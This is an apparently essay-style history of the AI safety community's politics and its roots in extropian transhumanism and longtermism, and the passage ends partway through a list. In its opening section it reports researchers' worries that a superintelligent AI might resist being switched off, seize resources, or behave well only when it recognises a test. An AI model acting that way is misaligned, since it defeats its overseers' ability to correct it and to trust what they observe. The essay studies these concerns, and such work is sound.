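# The politics of the AI safety community and its ties to transhumanism and longtermism

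## Who the AI safety community is, and what calling it centrist could mean

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy staff, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its members work in technology companies, universities, think tanks, government bodies and protest groups. Commentators have called it centrist, left-wing, libertarian and technocratic. They disagree partly because many early members came from transhumanism (the wish to improve human beings by technology) and many later ones from longtermism (the view that the far future should matter greatly in decisions made now). They also disagree because "centrist" can mean at least three things and because people still dispute what "AI safety" is.

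### Researchers, policy staff, funders and campaigners

The community is held together by a worry that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Sam Bowman's *AI Safety and Neighboring Communities* (2022), a guide for newcomers, starts from the possibility that future systems will reason and plan much better than people do. A system like this that pursued almost any goal hard enough would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Bowman's toy example is a machine that computes pi to ever more digits and eventually needs all of the sun's energy. A system could also understand human values well and have no motive to act on them, or behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests. Bowman reported a consensus in the field, as of 2022, that these risks could become concrete within about 4 to 25 years and carried a more than 10% chance of leading to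 a global catastrophe.

Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people want. Some try to read a model's internal computations (interpretability), some test whether a model has dangerous abilities, and others study how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Many work at universities or nonprofits, but many also work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build the most advanced systems. This troubles some insiders. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, compared it to a world in which people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. *The AI safety movement needs normies* (Transformer, 2026) describes the survey of 17 prominent safety experts in which he said this. The experts' main complaints about their own community were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was insular.

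Policy staff advise governments and draft rules. According to Bowman, in 2022 they mostly wanted to build expertise among officials, prevent military arms races and secure small changes in favour of safety research, and many of them thought nobody yet understood the problem well enough for sweeping regulation. The philanthropic money comes largely from donors close to effective altruism, above all the foundation Open Philanthropy. Campaigners address the public, and groups such as PauseAI want to halt the race for more powerful systems. In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race brought between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. The whole community is small, with roughly a thousand people working full time in its research and policy organisations in 2025.

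No firm line separates research from advocacy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley long treated persuading the public as a distraction, but by spring 2026 its president, Nate Soares, was touring with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and had spoken at the March protest. Other organisations have found the move into advocacy harder. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a television and video producer, as its director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down the AI laboratories a "proper reaction" to the race. Sherman said he regretted the language. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks expert credibility is one of the community's strongest assets and fears that a clumsy popular movement would ruin it.

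### The neighbouring movements

In *Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. By this definition, humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe without going extinct, for example if it survived forever under a machine's control. Writers on all sides use the term loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who appears to treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. The paper proposes keeping "existential" mainly for extinction.

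Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Bowman found that a related belief is somewhat common in AI safety, namely that superhuman AI, if people can control it, would end scarcity and let civilisation spread across the galaxy. People who believe this want to delay or reshape the technology so that they can eventually have it, which makes them awkward allies for anyone who simply dislikes AI.

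Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument is that what happens to people matters equally whenever it happens, and that future people could vastly outnumber those now alive. People can fear AI without accepting any of this. Bowman denied that longtermism and concern about AI are deeply connected, because an AI catastrophe would harm a huge number of people already living and would be a disaster under almost any reasonable ethics.

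Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its members give to global health and animal welfare as well as working on AI. They took up AI because they thought few people were working on global catastrophes relative to the stakes. The rationalist community formed around the website LessWrong and related blogs, whose readers try to apply explicit probabilities and careful reasoning to everyday life. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the community and wrote much of the early case for AI risk. One rationalist organisation ran workshops that pushed participants hard towards AI risk.

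AI ethics is research and advocacy centred on present harms of AI, such as discrimination, labour exploitation and concentrated power. Some of its best-known figures treat most of the movements above as one ideology, which they call by the acronym TESCREAL.

Apart from AI ethics, these circles overlap heavily. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) describes a single "epistemic community" that grew up around effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. In a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ahmed argued that members of this community have a lasting voice in debates about AI because they are spread across industry, academia and policy organisations. Still, people can belong to one circle without joining another. Many effective altruists don't work on AI, and Sherman knew nothing about the subject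 until he came across a 2023 magazine article by Yudkowsky. Transformer describes AI safety and effective altruism as distinct but so deeply entangled that the public can hardly tell them apart.

### Catastrophe only, or every harm from AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Some of the strongest objections came from other researchers working on AI's harms, who thought the letter dwelt on speculative dangers while companies were already hurting people. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe two stereotypes behind this dispute. The "Ethics" camp supposedly cares about injustice, attributes AI's harms to social causes and dismisses the hype, while the "Alignment"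 camp supposedly cares about extinction, treats the problem as technical and believes the hype. They consider this a caricature, since real people combine these positions freely and both groups want much of the same regulation. They do find a root disagreement over how likely AI systems are to escape human control. They also object to using "safety" to refer only to extinction, because that excludes harms such as those a biased police algorithm does to individuals.

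Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) sets out the possible definitions of the field most precisely. The Safety Conception defines the field as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, so it includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field exclusively or mainly to catastrophes from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, which excludes much philosophy and policy work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would endorse the broad Safety Conception if asked, but speak and act on the catastrophic one. Bowman's guide explicitly adopts a narrow definition of AI safety as the project of ensuring that AI progress does not end civilisation.

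Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad conception on two grounds. The first is that it explains what existing safety work has in common, because most experiments use present-day models and bear on small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. The second is that the broad conception should reduce more harm, since funders and governments would judge each project on its merits. Under the narrow conception, two teams could run similar experiments and only the team that mentioned future systems would get credit for safety research.

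One worry is that catastrophic risk would then get too little attention. They answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, and they suspect it deserves no more attention than it would get without that priority. That is a fair answer, but it leaves the dispute between the two camps unresolved, because the merit of research on runaway AI depends on how likely runaway AI is. The comparison also somewhat favours the broad community, which in their scenario always chooses by merit. A real one would follow fashions and overlook some problems, and specialists sometimes get more done by leaving a neighbouring problem to others.

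Counting papers does not settle who belongs to the AI safety community either. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an AI agent would accept correction. The review's method favours this result, because it searched for "robust" as well as "safe", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, and left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the argument about catastrophe takes place. The paper also argues that tying safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who do not share the outlook of effective altruists, rationalists or longtermists, and may harden sceptics against safety measures in general.

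Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and found 2,874 on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both. Over 80% of collaborations were within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. The separation is less complete among regular authors, about half of whom had used the vocabulary of both.

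These figures matter for the community's politics because the broad definition, which includes AI ethics researchers, would roughly double its size and move it to the left. In 2022, Bowman described AI ethics as openly part of the political left and adversarial towards large technology companies, and AI safety as inclined to avoid contentious politics. People who argue about whether the community is centrist usually mean the narrow group, but official usage is often broader. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points to the International AI Safety Report, which uses "safety" for the full range of risks from advanced AI.

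### Three claims in one word

Calling the community centrist may mean that its members hold moderate views, that its organisations avoid siding with a party, or that its supporters come from across the political spectrum. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Calling an AI safety organisation centrist could mean that its staff hold moderate views, that it is nonpartisan, or that its proposals draw support from across the political spectrum. An organisation can be centrist in one of these senses without the others. Suppose a Lakeside Institute has a single bill, which would make AI companies report accidents. If its staff are all committed socialists, its charter forbids endorsements, and only left-wing legislators vote for the bill, the institute is centrist only in being nonpartisan. If the staff are moderates but the director endorses one party's entire slate, and the vote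 is the same, only the staff are centrist. If the staff are socialists and the director still makes those endorsements, but conservatives who distrust AI companies join the left in passing the bill, the institute is centrist only in the breadth of its support.

So evidence for one claim proves little about another. Surveys can show what members think, but only if one looks at the spread of answers as well as the average, because ten socialists and ten libertarians can average out near the middle without including any moderates. Endorsements and donations show how an organisation positions itself. Votes, sponsors and opinion polls are needed to show support.

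According to Bowman, the community preferred coalitions to partisan fights because a political victory in the United States or the European Union alone does not remove a global risk if laboratories elsewhere carry on. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, calls for stricter nonpartisanship. It likens safety advocates who post about housing or the Middle East to an astronomer who discovers an asteroid on course for Earth and then tweets about zoning reform. It recommends that organisations take no positions outside AI, that public figures keep their other causes to themselves, and that the movement cultivate champions on the left and the right. These measures are meant to keep organisations nonpartisan and broaden support, without asking anyone to hold moderate opinions. They would be unnecessary if members had few strong opinions.

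One commenter on the essay doubted that such neutrality is harmless. The commenter thought an aversion to the left had led safety-minded people to join profit-seeking AI companies when they could have opposed them from the public side.

Drawing criticism from both sides does not make the community centrist either. In a remark to Politico that Transformer repeats, a former Biden official said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", the progressive senator, while the left in Washington thinks they are the devil. The remark shows how far apart Silicon Valley and Washington are, and it could be accurate even if all three claims were false.

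### Why one left–right line fits poorly

Every version of "centrist" assumes a line with a middle. *AIPolitics 18* (2026), by the political scientist Kyle Saunders, maps American politics on two axes. The economic axis runs from redistribution to free markets, and the social axis from liberal to conservative. In 1960 the boundary between the parties followed economics. By 2024, on this account, it had turned by about ninety degrees and divided educated cosmopolitans from populists. AI splits both parties. Saunders groups the Democratic-aligned senator Bernie Sanders and the antitrust regulator Lina Khan with the Republican senator Josh Hawley as opponents of AI, and the Democratic governor Gavin Newsom with the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance as supporters. The opponents sound alike but want different things. Khan fought corporate mergers, while Hawley concentrates on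 the legal immunity of online platforms. Saunders presents the map as a rough guide to elites and a much weaker one to voters.

Even this map has no clear place for AI safety. It puts Newsom on the pro-AI side, though he has vetoed one AI safety bill and signed another. A safety researcher may agree with Andreessen that AI will transform the world, agree with Hawley that AI companies need to be restrained, and hope that superhuman AI is eventually built.

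Attitudes to economic liberty do not predict much about views on AI risk. A libertarian who opposes licences for taxi drivers can favour them for a technology that might kill everyone, and a socialist who wants strict regulation can regard talk of extinction as advertising for AI companies. Bristow and colleagues noted in 2024 that both the left and the right included people who took uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismissed it. The community is also divided over trust in experts. Leicht is wary of explaining existential risk to the lowest common denominator, while Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls that attitude a kind of "anti-politics" and wants alliances with people worried about jobs, surveillance and data centres. Neither position is inherently more left-wing, although McCoy himself works with the left.

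The labels also mean different things in the United States and Europe. In the United States "liberal" usually means left of centre. In much of continental Europe it suggests free markets and individual rights, and a liberal party such as Germany's Free Democrats sits to the right of the Social Democrats. Saunders's essay contains both uses, with "liberals" for one wing of the Democrats and "classical-liberals" for free-market think-tank writers. Americans also often apply "left" to mainstream Democrats whom many Europeans would place in the centre. A researcher in Berkeley and one in Berlin who both tick "liberal" on a questionnaire may disagree about taxes, welfare and how far a state should regulate an AI company.

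## Transhumanist mailing lists and the first AI safety institute, 1988 to 2005

The oldest organisation in AI safety originally aimed to build superhuman AI as soon as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins founded it in 2000, after meeting on a transhumanist mailing list. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that his first design for such a system would have wiped out humanity.

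### The Extropians

In 1988 Max More (then called Max O'Connor) and Tom W. Bell, students at the University of Southern California, started a magazine called *Extropy*. They later founded the Extropy Institute and helped run an email list, Extropians, which became popular with transhumanists across the United States and Europe. People on the list discussed freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them (cryonics), copying minds into computers (uploading) and building machines atom by atom (nanotechnology).

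*Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), by the political theorists Bell and Taillandier, describes extropianism as a fusion of transhumanism with libertarianism. Max More drew on Nietzsche, the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand, and set out his philosophy as a list of principles, including "boundless expansion". He considered the market the most efficient way of coordinating people, and thought that concern for equality never justified interfering with individual rights. He rejected political parties, even libertarian ones. Some extropians would have kept a minimal state for policing and money, but most wanted private firms to take over even national defence. Tom Bell suggested settling in international waters, while More thought Earth would probably stay "statist" and looked to space.

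The libertarianism of the 1990s belonged to one generation of American transhumanists. Bell and Taillandier begin their history of the movement in Britain after the First World War with the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane and the crystallographer J.D. Bernal, socialists who thought capitalism had to end before human beings could be remade. The movement's centre later moved from Britain to the United States, and its dominant politics shifted from socialism to liberalism.

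### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky and Atkins had both been on the Extropians list for several years when they founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta in July 2000. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, used "singularity" to mean the point at which machines more intelligent than people start improving themselves and humans stop directing history. The founders thought within a few decades programmers could build a "seed AI", a system intelligent enough to redesign itself. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

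In the early 2000s Yudkowsky also ran his own mailing list, SL4, for people who already took such ideas seriously. The name stood for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale he had devised to measure how startling a person finds the future. Readers of SL4 could argue about what superhuman AI would do without first debating whether it was possible.

Yudkowsky was never a typical extropian. As a young man he disliked the ideas from Rand and Nietzsche in science fiction. He wrote that "the strong exist to serve the weak" and that they could fulfill this duty only by making everyone else equally strong. He wanted to raise everybody's intelligence, including his own.

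### The argument for speed, and how it failed

In 1997 Yudkowsky thought he could prove that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. He reconstructs the proof in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Either something matters or nothing does. If *p* is the probability that something matters, the expected value of any action is *p* times its value if something matters, plus (1 − *p*) times zero. The second term is always zero, so it can't affect which action is best, and people may as well act as though something matters. But they don't know what matters, and philosophers have failed to find out in 2,500 years. Yudkowsky concluded that people should build a mind clever enough to find out.

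He also responded to the fear that this mind would exterminate humanity. He argued that if anything matters, the superintelligence will discover what matters and act on it, so if it kills everyone, killing everyone must have been right. If nothing matters, there is no reason to object. He wanted to hurry because people were dying every day and because he feared that someone would build weapons with nanotechnology first.

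The proof's algebra is fine. Yudkowsky later pointed out that any constant would work as well as zero, since a value shared by all actions cancels out. The proof fails because it assumes that a mind that works out what is right must do it. Without that assumption, a superintelligence could kill everyone even though doing so was wrong, either because it never tried to work out what was right or because it did and had no motive to act on it.

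By 2001 he had moved to a compromise. He was writing about "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be good for people, but he treated friendliness as a precaution. He thought programmers should choose a design that would certainly be friendly over one that might not be. He was still unsure whether a superintelligence could devote the whole future to something as pointless as paperclips.

Yudkowsky's *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes how he gave up this doubt. While trying to write a science-fiction story, he imagined a physical effect, with no mind behind it, that forced a particular outcome and whatever earlier events were needed to produce it. Until then he had thought of two things that produce complicated designs, human intelligence and natural selection. The imagined effect was a third, and he asked what all three had in common. He concluded that each narrows the future to a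 small part of what is possible, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process.

On this view, an AI needs a model that predicts the outcomes of its possible actions and a function that ranks those outcomes. The quality of the model doesn't depend on the ranking, so the same machine with a different ranking would pursue different outcomes just as competently, and nothing in its intelligence would make it prefer outcomes that are good for people. Yudkowsky then realized that his 1997 design, so far as it was coherent at all, would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

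This account is Yudkowsky's own recollection, and he warns that he can't bear to reread his old writing and isn't sure in what order things happened. One reader who had been there thought much of the change came about a year earlier than he remembered. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index to these posts by Yudkowsky and Ruby, dates the whole process to roughly 2000 to 2003. There is contemporary evidence for at least the compromise stage. In a paper he first wrote in 2001, the philosopher Nick Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI for the danger that a badly programmed superintelligence, told to solve a mathematical problem, would turn the solar system into a calculator and kill the person who had asked.

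The new argument persuaded Yudkowsky that safety had to come before superintelligence. He still wanted superintelligence, and he still liked the alternative of enhancing people. A reader of Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) found a message from December 2002 in which Yudkowsky offered his ideas on increasing human intelligence to anyone with at least $100 million a year and a way around the American drug regulator. He wrote that nobody was paying for that and that computers kept getting faster.

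In the same discussion Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, raised an objection that AI companies still use. Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would miss important things. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful system, so the careful group would probably come second and have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness cannot be added to a finished machine, and that the people in a hurry had not understood even the basic problems he had already worked out. Another reader added that there is no point in arriving sooner at a bad outcome. This is a good answer to a group deciding whether to launch its own unsafe system, but it doesn't help much if someone else is going to launch one anyway, which was Legg's point.

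### A more respectable transhumanism

In 1998, while Yudkowsky still favoured speed, Bostrom and the British utilitarian philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom was then at the London School of Economics and belonged to the extropian circle. The founders wanted transhumanism to be academically respectable and open to people of many political views. They felt closer to secular humanism than to what Bostrom called the "Californian spirit" of the extropians.

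Their disagreement with More was about politics as well as style. Bostrom thought that a free market in enhancement could go wrong, especially in reproduction, and wanted the state to subsidise beneficial enhancements and outlaw harmful ones. He also doubted that competition would preserve everything people value, since leisure and play might vanish if they put those who enjoyed them at a disadvantage. A strict extropian would have rejected all of this as state interference.

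### Existential risk and the posthuman future

Bostrom's 2001 paper *Existential Risks* was published the following year (Bostrom 2002) and introduced the term "existential risk", which AI safety researchers still use. It already counted the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential risk, alongside extinction. The acknowledgements show how small this community was, since Bostrom thanked Atkins for comments and had presented the paper in Palo Alto at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology.

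The definition doesn't mention transhumanism, but Bostrom draws on it when he sorts the disasters into four kinds and has to decide what humanity's potential is. Three of the four descriptions refer to "posthumanity", by which he means a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater mental and physical abilities and much longer lives.

- In a bang, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. Nuclear war, an engineered virus or a badly programmed superintelligence could cause one.
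- In a crunch, human life goes on, but people can never develop into posthumanity. They might run out of resources, or live under a world government that stops technological progress for good.
- In a shriek, some people or machines do become posthuman, but what they achieve is only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom imagined a single uploaded mind that makes itself superintelligent and prevents anyone else from following.
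- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses almost everything of value, perhaps because evolution favours beings that do nothing but compete.

In Bostrom's scheme, only a bang requires extinction in the ordinary sense. If all governments agreed to ban advanced AI and human enhancement for ever, and the ban held, ten billion people might live in peace and good health until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable. Someone who only wanted to prevent extinction would welcome the first billion years, but Bostrom's definitions would make this outcome an existential disaster, a crunch. He accepted this consequence. He argued that people should not blame technology for existential risk, because failing to develop technological civilisation was by definition an existential disaster, so without technology they had no chance of avoiding one.

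Bostrom even considered whether delay could be a disaster. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, a smooth transition in eighty years, after most of them had died, would count as a "shriek". He left open whether a desirable future has to include them, but he returned to the losses from delay in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste".

Readers have to accept much less to agree with most of the paper. Bostrom thought crunches far less likely than bangs such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, which anyone can want to prevent. He put the chance of an existential disaster at no less than 25%, which he called a subjective opinion. One possible crunch he considered, under the heading of "dysgenic" pressures, was that less intelligent people might have more children over many generations. He dismissed the threat as too slow to matter, but critics have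 since used the passage to argue that the idea of existential risk has eugenic roots.

Nick Bostrom's policies would have appalled an extropian. He wanted an international framework for sharing the costs of protection. If a state refused to regulate nanotechnology capable of destroying the biosphere, he thought other countries should put pressure on it and, as a last resort, attack it preemptively. But he doubted that anyone could fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology, so he proposed "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people from them.

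His 2002 text was a founding work on the dangers of AI, but in it he put superintelligence on the list of technologies to speed up. He reasoned that it could help with the other risks, and in particular could shorten the time between the first dangerous nanotechnology and a defence against it. Yudkowsky had given much the same reason for haste in 1997.

### Who the transhumanists were

The sociologist James Hughes, who became the association's executive director, represented its left wing. In a 2004 book, he argued for "democratic transhumanism", a social-democratic programme in which the state would regulate enhancement technologies for safety and make them available to everyone through universal health care. Its supporters later preferred the word "technoprogressive". Also in 2004, the libertarian right and the liberal left fought over the association's direction, and it ended up leaning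 centre-left. Hughes and Bostrom then set up a think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, to promote this side of the movement.

Hughes surveyed the association's members in 2003, 2005 and 2007. Left-wing transhumanists outnumbered conservatives and libertarians combined by about two to one. By 2007, when the association had about 5,000 members, 16% of respondents called themselves technoprogressive. About two-thirds were atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular, and 8% were Christian. Most followers of Vinge's idea expected the singularity by 2050, but only a minority of respondents did, so the institute's central worry was a minority concern even among organised transhumanists.

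*James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), a hostile blog post, disputes this picture of the movement. It says that only a "vanishingly small minority" of transhumanists wanted a guaranteed basic income, a policy Hughes had presented as transhumanist, and that more of them would attack it as socialism. The post offers no figures, so the surveys are better evidence about the association. They are weaker evidence about transhumanists in general, because people who disliked the extropians' politics had a reason to join Hughes's association and convinced extropians had a reason to stay away.

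Although surveys showed that the association's members leaned left, Hughes says that libertarians and believers in the singularity campaigned for seats on its board in 2009 and pushed out the left. The winners included Patri Friedman, a promoter of floating cities and a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman. The association renamed itself Humanity+ at about the same time.

Hughes attributed the libertarians' influence partly to money from Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. Thiel began giving to the Singularity Institute in the mid-2000s, and Hughes later described him as its principal backer. He also paid for research on ageing and for "seasteading", the founding of independent cities at sea, which Tom Bell had proposed in *Extropy* in 1991. In 2011 and 2012 he was the main funder of a super PAC (a political committee with no spending limit) that supported the libertarian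 Republican Ron Paul.

Thiel's donations show that a right-wing libertarian thought the institute worth funding, but they don't explain its turn to safety, which Yudkowsky had made before the money arrived. Thiel has more recently attacked AI safety as a threat in itself.

### Two histories of the same people

Hughes describes the history of transhumanism as a contest between left and right, with a breakaway sect of believers in the singularity. He says the association gave up apocalyptic talk to become respectable, and the believers took over the audience for it. He calls the Singularity Institute "messianic" because it hoped that a few programmers would build a benevolent machine to save everyone from malevolent ones. In his view, this hope appealed to libertarians because, if superintelligence is coming whatever happens and governments are too slow to respond, politics hardly matters and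 a small private group can decide the outcome. Hughes thinks better of Bostrom's work on extinction, which he credits with making transhumanists take regulation and security policy seriously.

In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Apolline Taillandier (2021) finds three pictures of the posthuman future in mainly American writings since the 1960s, and traces each to a different liberal idea of who or what makes history. In the first, individuals remake themselves without limit. In the second, the market brings knowledge together and produces order that nobody planned. The third relies on adding up everyone's interests rationally over the long term. Taillandier's *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* describes a shift from dreams of revolutionary change, to the ethical use of enhancement, and then to preventing existential risk to preserve intelligence and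 civilisation.

Hughes therefore disagrees with Bell and Taillandier about what the turn to existential risk did to transhumanist politics. Hughes saw the Singularity Institute's version as an escape from politics into a technical fix. Bell and Taillandier see a political programme in Bostrom's version, in which states and companies would coordinate, experts would advise them, and some form of global oversight would limit both markets and national sovereignty. They think this programme had liberal commitments but could have conservative effects, because Bostrom and his colleagues later treated a stable balance of power as a safer starting point for the arrival of superintelligence. Hughes counted Bostrom as an ally of the technoprogressive left, whereas Bell and Taillandier place him, along with More, in the liberal mainstream that had displaced socialism.

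Although Hughes knew the people and ran the surveys, he also led the side that lost in 2009, which may have biased his account of the winners. His explanation fits Thiel and the seasteaders well but Bostrom's paper badly, since nobody who thought politics irrelevant would have justified pre-emptive war. Taillandier explains the texts better, but writes less about the rank and file, whose politics a history of leading thinkers can easily miss.

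### What common origins prove

The part of AI safety concerned with catastrophe grew out of transhumanism. The founders of the first institute met on the Extropians list, and the philosopher who defined existential risk had co-founded the main transhumanist association. Some critics infer that the field is still transhumanism in disguise. Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues in a draft chapter on effective altruism that the emphasis on safety was a strategy. Gleiberman says the movement replaced transhumanist optimism with talk of existential risk, while continuing to advocate the technologies that were supposed to cause it.

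The second half of this claim is true of Bostrom in 2002, who wrote openly that he wanted superintelligence early. The claim of strategy is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky. He changed his mind before effective altruism existed, and the argument that persuaded him was also a reason for his own institute to stop building what it had been founded to build, a conclusion that a strategist would be unlikely to choose.

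More's definition of transhumanism includes the study of a technology's "potential dangers", but *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* holds that an inquiry which found the dangers greater than the benefits would contradict the ideology. If so, a transhumanist who concludes that superintelligence should not be built is no longer a transhumanist on that question. If the definition is looser, it covers both people who want to build superintelligence and people who want to stop it, so the label can't be used to infer which of these someone wants.

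On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. The request alone doesn't erase his past, but his later conduct supports it, since the institute he founded to hasten superintelligence now campaigns against building it.

A fairer test is to ask which present aims people would have to give up if they stopped believing in a posthuman future. They could keep the aim of preventing AI from killing everyone. John Sherman, who came to the subject through a magazine article, did not need transhumanism to adopt it. But people would probably stop believing that a permanent ban on superintelligence would itself be a catastrophe, unless they had another reason to think so, such as the diseases that AI might cure.

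## The moral case from the far future, 2003 to 2022

Early transhumanists feared extinction partly because it would prevent a posthuman future, which most people neither expected nor wanted. In 2003 Bostrom argued that if the future could contain enormous numbers of happy people, then whatever stops them from existing causes an enormous loss. This reason to fear extinction does not depend on enhanced bodies or uploaded minds. Philosophers, many of them at Oxford, spent the next two decades developing the argument into longtermism, and donors sympathetic to longtermism paid for much of the growth of AI safety.

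### The sum in "Astronomical Waste"

An advanced civilisation could support people with the energy that stars radiate into empty space. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many possible lives are lost while nobody collects it. He puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about 10¹³ (10 trillion). He assumes that computers around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. That gives 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10³⁸ across the supercluster at any one time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second.

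For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom gives a second estimate, with ten billion biological humans around each star. That makes 10²³ people at a time and a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives for each second that space colonization is delayed. He thinks the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

Bostrom concludes from this that safety matters far more than speed, though the argument seems to favor the haste Yudkowsky had wanted in 1997. His reason is that a delay loses only a small part of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. He says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but his figures are enough to reconstruct it. Suppose the settled future lasts a billion years, which is short for a galaxy, with 10²³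 people living in each century. A billion years contains ten million centuries, so the whole future holds 10³⁰ lives. Cutting the risk by one percentage point saves 1% of those, or an expected 10²⁸ lives. A year's delay loses a hundredth of a century's lives, or 10²¹, so the cut in risk is worth 10²⁸ divided by 10²¹, or ten million years of delay.

The size of the population cancels out of this calculation. With 10³⁸ simulated people per century, the gain and the loss grow by the same factor, so the answer is still ten million years. The preference for safety over speed therefore depends on how long the future could last, and the population figures matter only for comparing existential risk with other causes, such as medicine for the poor. The calculation also doesn't show that people should build AI slowly. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because he thought it would protect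 humanity from other dangers, and the calculation doesn't undermine that reason because it is also about safety.

The argument assumes that welfare can be added up across people, and that a person's welfare does not count for less because many others are also happy, or for much less because it comes later. Bostrom shows that these moral premises can be relaxed slightly. For example, the good being added up can include friendship or noble character as well as pleasure. People most often disagree about the premise that failing to create a happy person is a loss.

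Bostrom also considers someone who rejects that premise and cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway. In 2003, extinction would have taken an average of 40 years of life from each of about six billion people. He ranks that loss alongside poverty and disease as a very important concern, but not an overriding one. But he adds that if there is even a 1% chance that people now alive will live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, perhaps because someone learns to reverse ageing, they have much to gain from its arriving early. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Someone who cares only about the living can therefore have more reason to hurry than someone who cares about everybody who might ever live.

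Later writers mostly dropped the concern with delay. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste*, they typically use Bostrom's phrase to mean what humanity would lose if it never expanded into space, or did so badly.

### From utilitarianism to longtermism

In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead argued that doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory matters most. He started from somewhat broader moral assumptions than Bostrom did, and there are more ways to improve that trajectory than making space settlement more likely.

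Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, weakened the premises further in *The Precipice* (2020). He defined an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential, and left open what that potential is. He proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then work out its goals in a "Long Reflection". He also argued that people who aren't utilitarians have reasons to care, such as obligations between generations. He added an empirical premise, that the danger is high now, and put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, with AI as the largest contributor.

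The most exact version is by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped to found effective altruism. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the view that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. By the far future they mean everything after, say, the next hundred years. Their main thesis concerns the most important decisions people now face, such as how a society spends its money. It has two parts:

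- Every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future.
- Every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

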